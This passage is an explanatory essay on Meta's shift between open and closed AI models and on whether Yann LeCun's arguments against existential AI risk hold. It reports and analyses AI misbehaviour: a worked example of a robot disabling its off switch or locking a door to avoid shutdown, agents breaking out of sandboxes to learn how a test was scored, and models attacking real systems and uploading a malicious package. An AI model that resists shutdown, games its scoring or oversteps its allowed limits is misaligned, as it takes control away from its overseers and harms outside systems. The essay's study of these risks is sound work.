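It is also unclear whether Fergus still heads FAIR. Meta kept the FAIR name when it made the lab one of MSL's four groups, but by October 2026 it was announcing new models under the names Meta AI Research and MSL. FAIR seems to still exist as a research group within this much larger division, but without the public role it had under LeCun and Pineau.

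### From Llama to Muse

In July 2024, Zuckerberg explained that Meta could give Llama away because, unlike its competitors, it did not make its money by selling access to models. But a year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would bring new safety risks (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

MSL's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. Many developers had built their projects on Llama and were worried, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta also gave selected customers early access to Muse Spark for use in their own software, which put the company in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

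On 10 August Zuckerberg changed course again. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer, under a licence that allows any use. It also promised to open the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched with closed weights five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September but would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

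Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights but uses 42 billion of them for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests. It fits on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Tse and colleagues had expected the largest open models to be too big for most attackers to run, and the fact that two desktop computers can hold this one makes that protection look weaker. The licence has limited commercial terms, under which many developers can use the model for free, so Muse Spark Open has open weights but is not open source.

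Business interest explains these decisions better than principle. Meta gave models away when it had no plans to sell them and closed its best one when it did. It then put the most permissive licence on its smallest new model, attached conditions to the large one and made no promise about the newest. Patience sees the reopening as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware it doesn't control, while Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated it as another attempt to rescue a struggling strategy. Safety probably played some part, since Meta gave the open version extra safety training. But safety can't explain the whole sequence, because the model Meta opened in October was a later version of the one it had kept closed in April.

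### Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone superintelligence

Zuckerberg defended the August releases in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejects a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict and any such system would have to favour some over others. He would rather give everyone a system that serves their own goals, so that people and their systems keep one another in check. He argues that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly, but that the courts would become fairer if everyone had one.

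That comparison works because a court gives both sides a turn and a judge decides, but an attacker with a biological weapon faces no such procedure. Defenders with equally good AI might still need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of medicines, which are good ideas whatever Meta releases. He also says that if harmful examples appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta can do that with a model on its own computers, but not with one that people have already downloaded.

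His argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. He accepts that such a system might get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to people's goals and only some to self-improvement. But on his own figure, a system with a tenth of the world's computing power would outweigh the other nine tenths by about eleven to one, unless they quickly got the same improvement. He also argues that if billions of people trust their personal agents, AI developers will have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Widespread trust would show that the agents are useful in daily life, but not how they would behave with far more power. In November 2026 Wang himself warned that superintelligence could disempower or wipe out humanity, and found it hard to imagine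 people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement.

### Who decided what was safe to release?

Meta had a Responsible AI team from 2019, which looked for problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. In November 2023 the company broke up the team and moved most of its members to GenAI. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the products and that the company would continue to invest in safety. People who work beside engineers can fix problems earlier, but they may find it harder to object to a launch when they report to the executive responsible for it.

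Formal rules on dangerous models came in February 2025 with Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It had three levels of risk:

- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, and Meta could not reduce that risk enough. Meta would stop development.
- **High:** the model would help significantly with such an attack without making it possible. Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.
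- **Moderate:** the model would not help significantly. Meta could release it with suitable precautions.

The word "uniquely" makes the top level a test of marginal risk, so a dangerous model might not reach it if a competitor had already released one like it. In April 2026, on the day it released Muse Spark, Meta announced a stricter successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework added the danger of loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop. LeCun had dismissed that danger for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

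Zuckerberg announced in his August essay that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. That is better than leaving the decision to one executive, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who try to restrain him.

Meta tested Muse Spark Open under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. It did not give those thresholds in the announcement. Meta published detailed results with the model but left the full evaluation report until after the weights were released, which it cannot undo.

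## Why does LeCun dismiss existential risk from AI, and do his arguments hold?

LeCun expects machines to match human intelligence in every field one day. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that scientists will then direct AI systems as a professor directs doctoral students, and that "we will still be their boss". He is confident because he thinks that language models can't become that intelligent, that intelligence doesn't make a machine want power, and that engineers can build limits into whatever comes next. The first argument could at most show that the danger is further off, because LeCun's own company is trying to build machines that would replace language models.

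### Can language models reach human-level intelligence?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a short calculation. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and suppose the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is:

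P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. According to PPC Land, LeCun put the formula on a slide at an NYU seminar and added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Under this formula, a more accurate model only delays the decline. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1 per cent, and about every 700 when it is 0.1 per cent.

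The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Miranda suggests comparing it with a process that can get back on track. Suppose, for illustration, that at each token a model has a 1 per cent chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 10 per cent chance of returning if it is off. As the answer gets longer, the chance that the model is on track at the end levels off at about 91 per cent.

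LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Some tokens are also riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9 per cent of tokens depended much on distant text, while grammar and nearby words largely determined the rest. If only those 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could go wrong, each with a 1 per cent chance, the answer would be right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent if every token could go wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has yet measured all the parts of their theory on a single test.

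Dependence between errors can also make accuracy worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on long, repetitive tasks, models' accuracy fell faster than LeCun's formula predicts once the tasks passed a certain length, apparently because early mistakes led to later ones. So pointing out that errors are not independent is not enough to refute his argument. Long answers can still be correct because models, or the software around them, catch mistakes. If a model got each step of a 100-step proof right only half the time, it would almost never complete the proof without checking. With a checker that rejected every wrong step and let the model try again, it would need about 200 attempts at individual steps, provided no correct step led to a dead end.

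By late 2026, models were producing long work that a single uncorrected mistake would have ruined. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page proof, found by one of its internal models, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. Five pages is perhaps 3,000 tokens, and with e = 0.01 the formula would put the chance of the proof being correct at less than one in a trillion.

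LeCun could answer that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", as he told Manyika, and he calls this method a very primitive kind of search. That may be fair, but then the formula is an objection to a way of using LLMs that companies have largely abandoned for hard problems.

LeCun's present claim is mostly about the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software.

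LeCun often compares an LLM with a small child, and he gave figures for the comparison in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. An LLM of that time learned from about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes. Fridman objected that language packs far more meaning into each byte. He had a point, because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind grow up just as intelligent, so the byte count alone proves little.

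LeCun's technical point is better. A model can give a probability to every possible next token, because the number of tokens is finite. Nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a model may predict a wall, but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. LeCun said that FAIR had spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting every detail, and that this had been "a complete failure". Meanwhile, LLMs could pass the bar exam, but no robot could learn to fill a dishwasher as quickly as a ten-year-old.

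In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind disagreed with LeCun, comparing next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produced great complexity. He also pointed out that models solve Olympiad problems they have never seen. That is good evidence that LLMs can reason, but weaker evidence that they can run a robot. LeCun may well be right that robots need a different design. But software that can break into computer networks can be dangerous without a robot body, and Kimi K3 broke into a simulated network in July 2026.

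### Does a machine need to want power?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a more general case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. People associate it with dominance because our ancestors were social and often violent primates, among whom clever individuals gained power and had more offspring. But orangutans, which are also intelligent, live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

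LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, even though it feels no hatred and has no instinct to survive. Staying on is an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps with the goal it was given.

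LeCun said he understood this perfectly well but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build such machines and "ridiculously stupid" about their goals. He gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself.
2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Its makers would also include a way to add new safeguards when it misbehaved.
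4. Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, as people are to viruses.
5. A second machine, designed only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The reply about finished errands doesn't apply to goals that never end, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another commenter had already given. The guardian machine would need safe goals of its own, so the problem of giving machines safe goals would remain. Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the best plan, since a robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to prevent robots that nobody can switch off.

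On safeguards, LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He agreed that it would be dangerous, but asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing posts simply to maximise clicks. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company with billions of users had chosen the wrong goal. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the bad effects and changed the goal.

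By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed goal, so people must be able to change it. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Russell wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing things whose value they don't know.

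Russell's argument about motives was stronger. LeCun and Zador showed that machines need not share our desire for status, but Russell's coffee robot would resist being switched off even without that desire, and LeCun accepted that something has to be done about the robot when he talked about brakes. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. That was a reasonable objection in 2019, but companies now sell agents that plan and act for hours.

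### Can engineers build the limits in?

LeCun's fullest answer is a design he calls objective-driven AI. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that works out what its actions would lead to before it acts. It has a world model, an actor, which proposes actions, and a cost module, which gives each state that the world model predicts a number for how bad it is. To choose an action, the machine goes through these steps:

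1. It estimates the present state of the world from its sensors.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each state, and the machine adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the machine repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a cheap plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the result and plans again.

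The cost of a state s is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and can include physical damage, low battery, wielding dangerous tools or the pain of people nearby. TC, the trainable cost, comes from a critic that learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so the machine doesn't have to simulate everything that might happen later. Each is a weighted sum of simpler costs, and another module adjusts the weights for each task. Safety limits would be among the costs, so the machine would avoid plans that broke them. An ordinary LLM doesn't check a token against such costs between choosing it and writing it.

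JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's way of making the world model work with video. One network turns the video into summaries, and another predicts the next summary instead of the next picture. The two learn together, so the summaries can leave out what nobody could predict, such as the texture of the carpet. The training has to stop the first network from producing the same summary for everything, which would be easy to predict but useless. JEPA could make planning in the physical world practical, but it doesn't help decide what should count as a cost. It may make that harder, because a cost can't depend on a detail that the summary has dropped.

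Steven Byrnes, who researches this problem full time, thinks the plan fails because of its costs. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points out that several of the suggested costs would give a machine reasons to seek control. A robot designed to avoid a low battery, for example, has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger. Costs meant to make the machine kind are harder still, because nobody knows how to write them. If engineers trained a network to recognise happy people who praise the robot, the robot might get an excellent score by keeping people on a heroin drip.

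Byrnes's deeper worry is that the planner searches for whatever scores well, and so tends to find cases the scoring network gets wrong. The critic can make similar mistakes about situations it wasn't trained on. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests design changes that might deal with his objections. That hope is reasonable, but proposing the changes means accepting that LeCun's version isn't safe as it stands.

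An invented example shows the difficulty. A robot loses 10 points if it fails to bring coffee, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Disabling the switch loses it 1 point for effort and removes the risk, so the robot disables it. The engineers then add a penalty of 5 points for touching the switch, which raises the loss from disabling it to 6. But the robot can also lock the door so that nobody reaches the switch. That loses it only 1.5 points, so it locks the door.

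| Plan | Cost before the penalty | Cost after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 2 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 6 |
| Lock the door | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty works as the engineers intended, but the robot locks the door instead. They could penalise that too, and then whatever it tries next. Or they could remove its reason to resist by setting no penalty for being switched off. But then, if the coffee machine was broken, the robot would do better to get somebody to switch it off than to report the failure and take a penalty of 10.

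LeCun would reply that this is ordinary engineering. Early jetliners lost their wings, he wrote in 2019, and early cars had no seat belts, and people fixed such faults as they appeared. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Fixing faults as they appear works when engineers can see a failure, survive it and still change the machine afterwards. A locked door in an office meets all three conditions. The comparison gets worse as machines get more capable, because they may search for gaps in their safety rules or behave differently during an inspection, which a jet engine doesn't do. Bengio argued in 2019 that more powerful agents find it easier to exploit a badly chosen goal and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react. LeCun expects progress to be gradual, and if he is right, engineers will have more chances to learn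 from small failures.

His own design also makes correction harder than he suggested in 2019, when he relied on people being able to change a machine's goals quickly. His 2022 paper proposes an immutable intrinsic cost, which neither learning nor "external modifications" can change, so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers could still replace the intrinsic cost between versions, but a machine that plans far enough ahead might treat its own replacement as a bad outcome and try to avoid it.

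### What the agents of 2026 were asked to do

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

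METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. LeCun is right that the containment failed. METR also found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting to rule the world. But nobody had asked them to organise themselves or attack another company. Breaking in helped them find out about the scoring, much as disabling its off switch would help a robot fetch coffee.

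Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents gives LeCun more support. Its Claude models broke into real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. The company had instructed them to attack and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did. Even so, it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A careful human tester who saw such evidence would have stopped to ask.

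So LeCun's description fits only if "what they've been asked to do" covers the goal but not the limits on how to reach it. Russell had warned about systems that pursue a goal past its intended limits, as these did. Better sandboxes would probably have prevented these incidents, and none of them came close to threatening humanity. But LeCun's case in 2019 depended on nobody being stupid enough to leave out safeguards. Seven years later he called the safety measures of leading laboratories horribly designed, which is a reason for more concern.

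### Where Bengio and Hinton part from him

In 2019, Bengio's position was roughly midway between that of LeCun and Zador and that of Russell. He thought people would probably learn to give machines safe goals, and that machines able to defeat those efforts were not coming soon. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 per cent risk to humanity. He also worried that somebody greedy or careless might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

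By June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio was arguing against LeCun at the Munk Debate in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent. LeCun's side won under the debate's rules, which count changes of mind, but most of the audience still supported the motion.

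Hinton did not take part, but he shared Bengio's worry. He argued that more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would probably seek it. He also thought digital minds had an advantage over ours, because many copies of a model can learn different things and share them directly. LeCun accepts that machines will overtake people, but unlike Hinton and Bengio, he expects developers to find the dangerous mistakes in time.
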